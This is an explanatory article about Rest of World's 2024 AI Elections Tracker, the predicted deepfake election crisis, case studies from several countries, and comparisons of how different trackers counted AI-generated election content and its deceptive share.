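# Rest of World's 2024 AI elections tracker and the predicted deepfake election crisis

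## What did people predict AI would do to the 2024 elections?

More than 60 countries, including India, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States, held national elections in 2024, which the press called the year of elections. These were the first elections on that scale since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought generative AI (software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request) to a mass public. Many experts, officials and companies predicted that people would use it to fill the campaigns with convincing lies. Rest of World, a nonprofit news outlet that covers technology outside the West, kept a public log of how people used AI around the voting, which lets readers compare the predictions with documented cases.

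Most of the fear was about deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes are one kind of AI-generated election content, which is anything people make with generative AI and use around an election, including satire and openly labelled campaign material. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning real footage. Misinformation is false content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Rest of World's log was an incident tracker, a public list of documented cases, each with a description, date and source.

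Published totals for the number of voters differ by a factor of two. Voronoi's *Extreme Weather Tops this Year's List of Global Risks* gave a total of 4 billion voters in 60 countries. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* counted countries with more than 41 percent of the world's population, or about 3.3 billion people. In 2024, the World Economic Forum gave "close to three billion" in *The Global Risks Report 2024* and "more than 3 billion" in *These are the biggest global risks we face in 2024 and beyond*. Both figures cover two years of elections. Figures near two billion also circulated.

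Much of the gap comes from counting residents as voters. The Forum's election map lists over 1.4 billion people in India and nearly 278 million in Indonesia as going to the polls, but those figures are the countries' entire populations. Roughly 30 percent of the four billion residents are under 18, and if six in ten of the rest voted, they would cast about 1.7 billion ballots. Two billion is therefore a plausible figure for voters, and four billion for the people whose governments were up for election. Some of the remaining difference comes from which countries and years were counted.

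### The warnings

A recurring prediction was that a fake would appear too late for anyone to correct it. McKenzie (2023), in *Is That Real?*, reported that political experts at the University of Virginia warned in August 2023 that operatives could turn an election by releasing deepfake attack ads at the last minute. That September, a suspect audio clip that spread two days before Slovakia's vote gave people a concrete example. The best-known description of the scenario came in December 2024, when Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who studies manipulated media, looked back on the year in *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. He said the "nightmare situation" was a bombshell image, video or audio clip on the day before the election, the day itself or the day after, which "would just set the world on fire". He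 added that going into the year he had worried more about "death by a thousand cuts", a steady stream of material that pushes a narrative without any single decisive fake, so it would be wrong to count him among those who predicted a bombshell.

The political consultants Julius van de Laar and Craig Oliver feared in April 2024 that AI could sway a close election. *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, 2024) related their fear to the 2020 US election, which was decided by 44,000 votes in three swing states, or around 0.03 percent of all votes cast. By this reasoning, a deepfake could change the result by persuading a small number of people in the right places.

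Some warnings were vivid but contained little that anyone could check later. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb" in a February 2024 *Financial Times* article, according to the Munich Security Conference (2024). *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a 2023 warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a 2024 claim that anybody who was not worried was not paying attention.

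Another worry was that a politician caught on tape could dismiss the genuine recording as a deepfake. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes in campaigns may be detectable but will it matter* reported in September 2023 that experts expected to catch most fakes but thought it impossible to prove a recording real. It added that AI developers saw a risk of an "epistemological dystopia". Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. A person can gain this advantage even if no deepfake has succeeded, as long as the public has heard of deepfakes.

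### What the Global Risks Report ranked

Later writers cite the World Economic Forum's report more than almost any other document as proof that experts expected trouble, and they often treat two of its rankings as one. The Forum surveyed 1,490 experts from academia, business, government and civil society between 4 September and 9 October 2023. It asked them to choose up to five risks most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2024. Extreme weather came first with 66 percent, and "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second with 53 percent. The Forum also asked how severe each of 34 risks would be over two years. "Misinformation and disinformation" came first in that ranking, with an average score of 4.7 out of 7, and its definition did not mention AI. A separate entry, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", came 29th.

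The experts ranked false information of every kind, not just the kind made with AI, as the worst risk of the next two years. They ranked AI-made false information second for 2024 alone. The 53 percent figure is hard to interpret because the 2024 list had no option for misinformation made without AI, so anyone worried about false information in general could choose only the AI option.

The Forum contributed to the confusion. A World Economic Forum (2024) article about the report attributed its three main changes since the previous year, including the top two-year risk, to the spread and possible misuse of generative AI. The report's chapter on false information also discusses voice cloning and counterfeit websites at length, and warns that false content could "seriously destabilize" the legitimacy of new governments. That link to AI came from the Forum's own analysis, not from the respondents'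 rankings. Simon and Altay, who are sceptics, made a different slip when they wrote that leading voices had listed adverse outcomes of AI as a potentially severe two-year risk, without mentioning that it ranked near the bottom of the 2024 table.

Concern also varied by country. In a separate Forum survey of business leaders, misinformation and disinformation ranked first among national risks in India, sixth in the United States, 11th in Mexico and the United Kingdom, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa. Computer Weekly's *Davos 2025* (2025) reported that the expert panel ranked them first again a year later.

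Polls found that the wider public was worried too. The Munich Security Conference noted a 2023 poll of 16 countries by UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, in which a majority in every country worried about AI being used to spread disinformation. Simon and Altay cite an eight-country survey in which 84 percent were concerned about AI-made fake content, and a survey of AI researchers in which 86 percent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. People can worry about things they think unlikely, so these surveys don't show what respondents expected to happen.

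A forecasting site provided an actual probability. Its users bet play money on *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, a question about the 2024 US presidential campaign. Under terms set in advance, a deepfake counted only if it was apparently made to influence the election, it reached at least 100,000 voters, and many people still believed it after it was conclusively debunked. The bets implied a 26 percent chance. One user pointed out that the robocalls imitating President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary had reached up to 25,000 voters, a quarter of the threshold. The bettors were not a panel of experts, but their estimate was much less alarming than the headlines.

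At the Munich meeting in February 2024, major technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a commitment to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Its goals included limiting the election material that AI tools would produce and labeling or watermarking their output. The Munich Security Conference found the early follow-through "somewhat piecemeal" but thought that it had probably made effective deceptions harder to create. This makes the forecasts harder to judge, since a quiet year could mean that the warnings were wrong or that people acted on them.

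### The same warnings in 2018 and 2020

People had warned of a deepfake crisis twice before. The Verge's *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem* recounted in 2019 that the press began covering deepfakes at the end of 2017, and that leading American newspapers published many articles through 2018 on the threat to public debate. In 2018 Tim Hwang, who had long doubted the threat, arranged a bet among researchers on whether a significant deepfake would emerge by the end of the year, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*.

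The doubters' predictions held up in 2018. Hwang (2018), in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them*, noted that December that deepfakes had not appeared in the US midterm elections, and InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that they had affected the results. The closest example The Verge could find was a short-lived anti-Trump video in Belgium, which a known political group had openly sponsored and made with ordinary effects software. Hwang said he was betting that deepfakes would not make a significant appearance in 2020 either.

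The warnings returned anyway before the 2020 election. At a congressional hearing in June 2019, the law professor Danielle Citron told lawmakers that deepfakes could tip an election, and a 2020 headline described deepfakes as "coming for American Democracy". Deepfakes again did not influence the result, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) concluded. Cruder material had more success, such as a viral video that supposedly showed Joe Biden wearing a wire at a debate but actually showed a crease in his shirt.

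*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) argues that the many warnings about deepfakes together created the conditions that kept malicious ones away in 2020. Farid gave a simpler explanation in NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020). He compared a deepfake to a bazooka and a spliced video to a slingshot, and said "the slingshot works". Farid's explanation seems stronger, because warnings about deepfakes don't explain why people who were clearly willing to deceive voters found cheapfakes sufficient.

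These two misses should have counted less against the 2024 forecasts if deepfakes were absent because they were too difficult to make, since the cheap and easy tools of 2023 removed that obstacle. But if propagandists had little use for deepfakes, better tools would change much less. The Verge had already taken this second view in 2019, pointing out that a false story about Pope Francis endorsing Donald Trump spread widely in 2016 without any video evidence.

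### The doubters

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the fullest case against the alarm before 2024. They disputed the claims that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it better to each reader.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them, and a small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions reads most of them. Producing more would not increase the amount of attention people have. On quality, they noted that Photoshop had long let people make convincing fakes, and that AI could improve reliable journalism too. Because people see so much more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation by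 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news before the net effect favored misinformation. On tailoring, generative AI does not make it cheaper to reach people, which is the expensive part, and studies of targeted political advertising find small effects at best.

They were less worried than many others about the liar's dividend, the chance for politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake. Trump had questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years before the current tools existed, and they thought the success of such denials depended more on partisanship and prior trust in the speaker than on the technology.

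Zeve Sanderson, Sol Messing and Joshua Tucker made a related argument in January 2024, which the Munich Security Conference cites for the point that most disinformation reaches only a small fraction of voters, most of them already highly partisan. Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos questioned the assumption behind the warnings that influence operations work by changing people's minds. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that they set out to "agree with people's worldviews, flatter them, confirm them", and a fake does not have to be very good if it doesn't need to persuade anyone. The historian Daniel Immerwahr, in The New Yorker's *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)* (2023), thought people were good at sensing when someone was deceiving them.

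Some early data also supported the doubters. Of more than 300,000 notes that users of the social network X had written over about a year to correct or add context to posts, Brookings found that a little over 1 percent mentioned AI-related terms. Among about 1,300 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated false since ChatGPT's launch, the share was 6 percent. Both figures probably undercount AI content, since they depend on somebody noticing it.

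The sceptical case had two weaknesses. First, a small average effect can still exceed a margin of 44,000 votes in a close election, and evidence that persuasion is usually weak cannot rule that out. Second, Simon, Altay and Mercier conceded that their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they could not exclude a larger harm in other countries, which are the ones Rest of World covers.

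### Four meanings of "a deepfake crisis"

People on both sides were often arguing about different claims, because "a deepfake crisis" can mean at least four things, and some of them can be true while others are false.

The prediction of a deepfake election crisis may mean that AI-generated content will be common. A test of this claim needs a proportion, such as the share of all fact-checked election claims that involve AI. An incident tracker only counts AI cases, and it misses those that nobody recognised as AI.

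The prediction may mean that much AI-generated election content will deceive people. To check this, someone has to go through the cases one by one and separate fakes meant to pass as real from parody, labelled adverts and candidates' own translated speeches. Sorting by intent may still miss some content that deceives, since some viewers will believe a joke.

The claim that AI will change a result requires far more evidence. It would have to show how many voters saw or heard the content, how many of them changed their vote or stayed at home because of it, and whether that number exceeded the winning margin. A surprise defeat after a fake, as in Slovakia, does not establish that the fake changed the result.

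The prediction that AI would erode trust could be true even if deepfakes stayed rare. Researchers could test it with surveys that follow the same people through a campaign, and with experiments on whether voters believe a politician who calls a genuine recording fake. It would still be hard to tell what caused any fall in trust during 2024. Simon, Altay and Mercier warned that excessive alarm about AI can itself reduce trust in accurate news, so the predictions might have contributed as much as the deepfakes.

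## What did Rest of World's tracker record, and how was it made?

Sophie Schmidt, daughter of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, founded Rest of World in 2020, and the Schmidt Family Foundation provides most of its funding. The outlet launched its 2024 AI Elections Tracker on 16 April 2024 with cases going back to the start of January, and planned to add more through the year.

Victoria Turk, Rest of World's features director, explained the tracker's purpose in *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* (2024), an interview that the Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted from the Reuters Institute. She wanted to get past theoretical concerns about AI and democracy and find out how people were using the tools. She also thought Western newsrooms were looking mostly at English-language material, perhaps around the American and British elections, and less at Latin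 America, Africa and Asia. Sceptics of the predicted crisis had little evidence from those regions, so reporting there could have helped either side of the argument.

In its introduction to the tracker, reproduced in beSpacific's *2024 Election Trackers* (2024), Rest of World wrote that more than 2 billion people in 50 countries would go to the polls, and that people were already "widely" using AI-made material to misinform the public, and also to baffle or amuse it. The project had no way of measuring how widely people used such material. The Reuters Institute was more cautious when it introduced its interview with Turk, writing that there was not yet much evidence of AI playing a significant role in the year's elections. Both could be right, since people can use AI a great deal without much effect on elections.

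### How a case became an entry

Most entries came from local journalists. Rest of World had contributors in nearly every region outside the West and asked them to look for AI in or around their own countries' elections. The contributors pitched what they found to the editors, much as they would pitch a story. Readers could also submit examples, and Turk said a few did on the first day.

Readers probably supplied only a small part of the total. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, compared eight projects that logged political or harmful uses of AI, including Rest of World's. Five of the projects invited submissions from the public, but the teams that CDT interviewed generally received very few, and some received none.

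The contributor then had to establish that someone had used AI. This was often easy because many people said so openly, and Turk noted that some were showing off their skill with the new tools. When the maker was hiding it, the team had to do what she called "a bit of detective work". Online detection tools score how likely it is that AI produced an image, video or recording, but Turk did not consider any of them foolproof. Linzer and colleagues likewise describe the public image detectors as unreliable and sometimes contradictory, and say that audio and text can be even harder to check because they offer fewer clues. The team therefore also consulted outside researchers and local fact-checking organisations.

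Some of the checking relied on visual clues, such as a mouth moving out of time with the words, and some was ordinary reporting. A journalist who knows the local politics may see that an event in a video is very unlikely to have happened, and can then find out whether the people in it were in that place at that time. This kind of check can prove a scene is false but not that AI made it, because someone with photo-editing software could have produced the same picture. Researchers at Purdue University, who ran a similar database, told CDT they had trouble telling AI images from photoshopped ones for the same reason.

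Once satisfied, the contributor tried to find out who had made the item, why and with which tools, and how it was spreading. The team then added a summary to the tracker's timeline, with context and links to the original post. Readers could filter the entries by month, country and platform. Turk's team planned from the start to update entries if the facts changed, and tried to note whether a platform had removed or labelled the material.

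Posts like these often disappear because the platform or the person who posted them takes them down. Turk wanted to save copies so that later readers could see what voters had seen, though in the spring of 2024 her team was still working on this. The team also reserved the right to withhold an item in rare cases if showing it could be especially harmful. The archive may also need to be preserved soon, because Rest of World announced on 26 October 2026 that it would stop publishing as a standalone outlet at the end of January 2027.

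### What counted as an entry

Contributors looked for any use of generative AI connected with an election, regardless of who had made it, their intent or the type of media. Turk said that "we're not taking a view on whether this is good or bad". Memes that mocked an opponent or celebrated a favourite qualified, as did campaign material that a party had produced openly.

This breadth is the main reason the tracker is useful for judging the predictions. If Rest of World had logged only harmful uses, every entry would have seemed to support the warnings, and readers would not have seen what else people were doing with the technology.

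Despite its breadth, the tracker did not record every incident. Rest of World promised "the most noteworthy incidents" in its description of the project, which appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Rest of World Elections AI Tracker* (2024). Linzer and colleagues also describe the tracker as a selection of examples rather than a comprehensive database. At the launch, Turk had the somewhat different aim of collecting as many examples as possible. An editor choosing noteworthy cases will probably leave out repetitive ones. If one country produced a single chatbot candidate and 500 near-identical memes, a list of noteworthy examples might contain one of each, and a reader who counted the entries would wrongly conclude that the two were equally common.

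A chart of the entries by month would also mostly show when countries voted and where Rest of World had people looking. In the spring of 2024 most entries concerned Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, because those countries had already voted. Turk expected the number of entries to rise and fall with the electoral calendar, with more from Mexico and South Africa as their elections approached. The chart would provide little evidence about the American campaign, the subject of many of the predictions, because the outlet does not cover North America or Western Europe.

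None of the three filters sorted entries by intent, so they gave no quick way to find the share that were deceptive.

### Pakistan, Belarus and Mexico

Turk gave Pakistan as an example of a party using AI to reach its own voters. Former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison during the campaign, so his party used AI to let him give a video speech to his supporters. GZERO Media described this as deepfake technology that simulated his voice and image, and reported that his allies, who ran as independents, won the largest share of the vote. But the speech carried his own side's message, and supporters who knew he was in prison had good reason to suspect that he hadn't filmed it normally.

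In Belarus, the opposition created an AI candidate, powered by ChatGPT, that answered people's questions about politics. Turk said that doing so might have been dangerous for a real opponent of the government. The candidate was not a deepfake, because it did not imitate a real person and its makers presented it as AI.

In both countries, people used AI to get around a government that could jail them for speaking. Linzer and colleagues mention a similar case from Venezuela, where journalists had AI avatars present the news about a contested election to hide their own identities and avoid arrest. The public debate about AI and elections was mostly about deception, and a tracker limited to established democracies would have been much less likely to record these uses.

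The Mexican entry is closer to what the forecasters had in mind. An account on X posted an altered image of Xóchitl Gálvez, the main opposition candidate for president, in which she appeared to wave the national flag upside down at a rally. GIJN reproduced the entry and described the image as a false portrayal. Even without an elaborate story, the picture could make her look careless or disrespectful towards her own country. In its short description, GIJN doesn't say how many people saw the image or whether they believed it, so the entry is good evidence that someone tried to deceive people but doesn't show whether the attempt worked.

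Gálvez lost to Claudia Sheinbaum, who won nearly 60 percent of the vote. Laura Zommer, who wrote the CDT report's chapter on Mexico, found that AI was less widespread and less revolutionary in the campaign than many had predicted, although fake images and audio did affect candidates, particularly in local races. Mexicans were filling more than 20,000 posts that day, so a contributor watching the national campaign could easily have missed a fake about a candidate for mayor.

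International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, also found that people used AI both to mislead and to engage voters in Mexico and Brazil. It was especially concerned about non-consensual and demeaning content, which disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates. A responsible editor is most likely to withhold this kind of material, so readers of a public tracker would find it harder to judge than an image they can see, such as a picture of a flag.

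### Bangladesh and Indonesia

Turk did not name the entries from Bangladesh and Indonesia. The following cases come from other reporting on the same two elections. They may not have been in the tracker, but they show what its contributors had to sort through in the first weeks of the year.

Bangladesh voted on 7 January 2024. Around polling day, two deepfake videos on Facebook appeared to show two independent parliamentary candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2, announcing their withdrawal. Aman, writing for the Bangladeshi verification group Dismislab, explained that the makers had animated still photographs and added computer-generated voices, and that the two videos used very similar wording. The Facebook pages that spread them, Bornil Bogura and Gaibandha Gazette, had opened on the same day. The similar wording and shared opening date suggest that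 one person or group was behind both videos.

The caption on the Nigar video added that she was withdrawing on the prime minister's orders, according to The Daily Star's *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook* (2024). The Indian fact-checking site BOOM dated both videos to the eve of the vote, but Raso's fact-check for Dismislab, *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, dated the Nigar video to election day. Either date fits the last-minute scenario that Hany Farid later called the nightmare.

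Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* reported that the Nigar video confused many voters, but Nigar still won her seat. Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, and BOOM thought it might be impossible to establish what part the video had played. Everyone knew beforehand which party would win the most seats nationally. But the two videos show that someone could carry out the last-minute scheme cheaply, with photographs and two new Facebook pages, in constituencies that few people outside the country were watching.

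The best-known Indonesian deepfake was much more open. It showed Suharto, the general who ruled the country for more than three decades and died in 2008, addressing voters ahead of the February election. Its makers had cloned his face and voice. Chen reported for CNN that the three-minute video had more than 4.7 million views on X and had spread to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of Suharto's former party Golkar, said publicly that the video was meant to remind people how important their votes were. The Conversation (2024) counted it among the deepfakes that were fairly easy to debunk. Few viewers can have thought that a man dead for over 15 years was commenting on the election. The video may still have moved some of them, since an appeal to nostalgia can work without fooling anyone.

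Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and eventual winner, appealed to younger voters on TikTok with a chubby-cheeked AI cartoon of himself. GZERO Media wrote that "it worked", but its only evidence was that he was the presumed winner, which doesn't show that the cartoon helped. The cartoon deceived nobody about the facts, although a critic might say it softened the former general's image.

Other Indonesian videos are harder to classify. TikTok clips showed Prabowo and his rival Anies Baswedan speaking fluent Arabic. The news site Context reported that the clips were AI-made and unlabeled. They were presumably flattering in a country with a large Muslim majority, and some viewers may have thought they were real. A contributor who didn't know who made them could not tell whether they were jokes, tributes or deliberate attempts to make a candidate look more learned than he was.

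### What a log of examples misses

Some uses of AI leave no visible evidence for a contributor to find. Linzer and colleagues mention a service built on ChatGPT that sold speeches and campaign plans to Indonesian candidates. A listener cannot tell that a chatbot drafted such a speech, so a journalist would learn about it only if someone involved disclosed it. CDT's own research on American campaigns found many such uses, including data analysis and scripts for canvassers, that had not been apparent during the election.

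The tracker also had no obvious place for genuine recordings that politicians called fake, because its contributors had to verify that someone had used AI. Rest of World had covered such a case in 2023, when an Indian politician blamed AI for three damaging audio clips. The outlet had the clips tested, and experts concluded that at least two were authentic. The Purdue database did include real images that people had presented as deepfakes.

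It was difficult for anyone outside the social media companies to establish how many people a post had reached. In 2023 Twitter, now X, announced that it would end free access to its data, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to see how posts spread. One American tracking team had to drop the engagement score it had used in 2020 because it could no longer gather the figures. Even an exact view count would not show how many voters had seen a video. The 4.7 million views of the Suharto video probably include repeat views and views by people who could not vote in Indonesia.

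A list of separate incidents is also poorly suited to recording gradual changes, such as voters becoming less willing to believe what they see, because there is no single post or date to log.

### What the editors concluded

Michael Zelenko of Rest of World gave CDT his own view on 17 December 2024, when nearly all the year's voting was over. He said it was rare to come across material "actually intended to deceive". He thought misinformation was already very cheap to produce and that AI made it cheaper, but that AI had not supercharged it or had the destructive effect around the world that he and his colleagues had thought possible. Rest of World published its retrospective, *How AI shaped global elections in 2024*, on 8 April 2025.

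His first observation deserves some weight because it comes from a year of local reporting in countries that most other researchers neglected, by an outlet that had taken the threat seriously. The tracker has two opposing biases, though. Openly declared AI is easier to confirm than a good fake, so the entries may include too few deceptions. But journalists are drawn to scandal, and a fake withdrawal video makes a better story than a translated speech, so the entries may also include too few harmless uses. A New York University team that kept its own archive told CDT that most of the harmful uses it found had already been in the news, while its original research mainly added harmless ones. If Rest of World's contributors were also drawn to scandal and still seldom found attempts to deceive, such attempts were probably a minority of the AI content that people recognised. Zelenko gave no percentage,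 so it is unclear how rare he meant by "rare".

He had much less evidence for his judgement about effects. The tracker didn't measure how voters responded, so his view that no single item was decisive is an informed impression. His more pessimistic remark that AI had "made the information space louder and noisier and trashier" and had destroyed people's faith in what they see may be true, but the tracker's entries can't confirm it.

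Zelenko also doubted that anyone could define AI-made disinformation clearly enough to ban it. The Indonesian clips of candidates speaking Arabic, for example, were false, unlabelled and possibly persuasive, but a rule strict enough to remove them might also remove jokes made by supporters.

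## How common was AI-generated content, and how much of it was meant to deceive?

AI-generated content appeared in most of the countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, but it made up only a small part of the false material that fact-checkers examined. Researchers sorted only one set of cases by intent, and about half of those were attempts to deceive. This last figure is the least reliable because journalists chose most of the cases.

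### Kapoor and Narayanan's 78 cases

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most direct attempt to measure intent. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every entry in WIRED magazine's worldwide log of AI use in elections and judged whether each item's maker had meant to mislead. They counted a fake recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, an openly translated speech, or a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's honest question.

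They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the others were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and excluding them lowers the deceptive share to 35 of 74, or 47 percent. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the campaign's materials. One candidate in California had lost his voice to laryngitis, so he typed messages and had a clone of his voice read them to voters.

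Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they had a position to defend. But their sorting rule is clear enough for others to apply, and when an early version of the essay overstated their case by saying that most AI use was not deceptive, they corrected it.

They also estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One supposed deepfake in WIRED's log turned out to feature a hired actor. But these estimates are per item. A presidential campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that cost might deter someone with a grudge against a local candidate, and making a thousand versions would be expensive.

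### Were all 215 incidents disinformation?

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, built a larger database from media reports. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) counted 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. Four-fifths of those countries had at least one incident. Political candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents and foreign actors 20 percent, while 46 percent had no known source.

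*Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a paper from the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, wrongly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. According to the press release from IPIE (2025), the database covers all reported political uses of generative AI, including voter targeting, which need not involve deepfakes. The CIVICUS paper also reports that 38 percent of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial. If that group is the quarter of incidents that IPIE attributed to candidates and parties, about 20 of the 215 were beneficial uses by candidates and parties alone.

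IPIE found that 69 percent of the incidents, or roughly 148, "were described as having a harmful role in the election". This is higher than Kapoor and Narayanan's figure, but it measures reported harm rather than intent to deceive. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date, for example, does harm without anyone intending it. The descriptions also came from press coverage, which favours harmful cases. When nobody knows who made an item, judging its purpose is partly guesswork.

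### Other counts

The German Marshall Fund (GMF), an American foreign-policy organisation, counted only deepfakes and other AI-made audio, images and video. GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 133 deepfakes in 30 countries and reports that 39 percent of the elections held since the autumn of 2023 had a significant deepfake campaign. It does not give the share of deepfakes that were meant to deceive, but says artistic campaign promotion was as much a part of AI use as intent to deceive, and that many of the images were not very believable.

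Purdue University's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database has a different purpose. According to *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2023), it goes back to 2017, focuses on the United States and includes cheapfakes as well as deepfakes. Coders record the apparent goal of each item, such as satire or damage to someone's reputation. The database had more than 700 records when Linzer and colleagues compared the trackers, but not all of them were AI fakes from the 2024 elections.

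The first phase of the Purdue project also left out audio-only recordings, such as the fake Biden robocall, because its creators thought people were more inclined to believe what they see. That excluded a lot, since at least a quarter of the cases in GMF's data must have been audio alone (69 percent included AI-made audio, and 44 percent combined two types of media).

Sam Stockwell of Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted only AI disinformation and deepfakes that went viral. He found 16 cases in the 2024 UK general election and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined.

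Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, found that AI content made up less than 1 percent of fact-checked misinformation on its platforms, according to CIVICUS.

| Count | What it counted | Where and when | Number | Share deceptive or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | AI uses in WIRED's log | Worldwide, 2024 | 78 | 50% deceptive, or 47% without scams |
| IPIE | All reported political uses of generative AI | 50 countries, 2024 | 215 | 69% described as harmful |
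| GMF | Deepfakes that drew press or expert attention | 30 countries, from September 2023 | 133 | No figure; promotion as much a feature as deception |
| Walker and colleagues | Political deepfakes and cheapfakes | Mainly the US, from 2017 | Over 700 | Goal coded item by item |
| Stockwell | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | UK; EU and France, 2024 | 16; 11 | No figure |
| Meta, via CIVICUS | AI content among fact-checked misinformation | Meta's platforms, 2024 | Under 1% | All rated as misinformation |

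### How the measure changes the verdict

Accurate figures can make the amount of AI-generated content sound either alarming or reassuring. There was a significant deepfake campaign in 39 percent of elections, and 80 percent of countries had an AI incident. But the 215 incidents across 50 countries average out to 4.3 per country over a whole campaign. India and the United States had 30 each, so the other 48 countries averaged little more than three.

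These figures are consistent because a country counts toward the 80 percent after a single incident, and further incidents don't change the figure. "Significant" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. GMF's *Spitting Images*, which sets out the tracker's method, includes a deepfake if it got enough attention for international news coverage or a fact-check, which can happen even if few voters saw it.

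The figures don't measure how many people saw the content. The Suharto video, which drew millions of views, would count as one incident, the same as an image seen by a few hundred people.

The choice of what to count can obscure even more. Linzer and colleagues note that Indian candidates used deepfakes of themselves to send voters personalised messages, and cite a WIRED headline about "millions of deepfakes". IPIE counts 30 incidents for all of India. These figures can both be right, since one candidate's automated calls to a million voters are one incident but a million pieces of AI-generated content. The Abundance Institute's tracker had more than 46,500 entries on the American election alone because it collected news articles about AI rather than cases of its use.

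### AI's share of false content

The News Literacy Project, an American education group cited by Kapoor and Narayanan, found that cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the 2024 US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

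A ratio of seven to one puts AI at 12.5 percent of the two kinds combined, and a ratio of 20 to one puts it at just under 5 percent. The 6 percent share that Brookings found among PolitiFact's false ratings falls between the two. Meta's figure is lower still, though Meta had an interest in reporting a small number and published few details behind it. AI could have been the main source of false election content in 2024 only if the checkers missed an enormous number of AI fakes.

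Foreign operations used AI much more. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which tracked allegations of foreign interference in the 2024 US election, listed generative AI as a method in 39 of 90 cases (43 percent), according to Linzer and colleagues. An operation counts even if it used AI for only one task among many, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the published content was AI-made. Still, it suggests that professional propagandists had adopted the tools faster than one would guess from the totals for all false content.

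### Which way the errors run

The trackers that Linzer and colleagues compared had similar weaknesses, and most of them make the totals too low.

Reliance on press coverage is probably the largest source of bias in the counts. GMF required credible reporting for every entry, looked mainly at English-language media and wanted a second source when only a local outlet had covered a case. Such rules exclude rumours, but also much of what happens in small countries and local races. They lower the total and, because the press favours scandal, raise the deceptive share. GMF also treated several deepfakes with the same story and similar timing as one campaign, so the two fake videos of candidates withdrawing in Bangladesh might have counted as one.

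Kevin Paeth of the AI Incident Database told CDT that some harms would become less newsworthy as AI tools spread, even if the risk stayed the same or grew. A tracker built on press reports could therefore show a decline while use was rising.

When detection is unreliable, missed fakes lower both the total and the deceptive share, while a photoshopped picture or a hired actor wrongly logged as AI raises the total. The Purdue team warned that detection may get harder as AI tools improve.

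The loss of platform data makes cases harder to find, and the public submitted few, so the totals are lower than they would otherwise be. Without that data, trivial items also count as much as popular ones.

A tracker misses almost all private messages unless somebody passes them on. GMF found that many of its cases had started in WhatsApp groups, and those were only the ones that spread outside the groups. The totals are therefore clearly too low, but it is unclear how this affects the share that was deceptive, because people share family jokes and candidates' greetings in the same groups as fake recordings.

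These weaknesses mean that the true number of AI items in 2024 was well above any tracker's total, perhaps by orders of magnitude if every personalised message counts. Some of them make the deceptive share look too high, and others make it look too low. The press's bias probably has the largest effect, which would make deception a minority of all AI use, but nobody has measured this.

### Obvious and hidden AI

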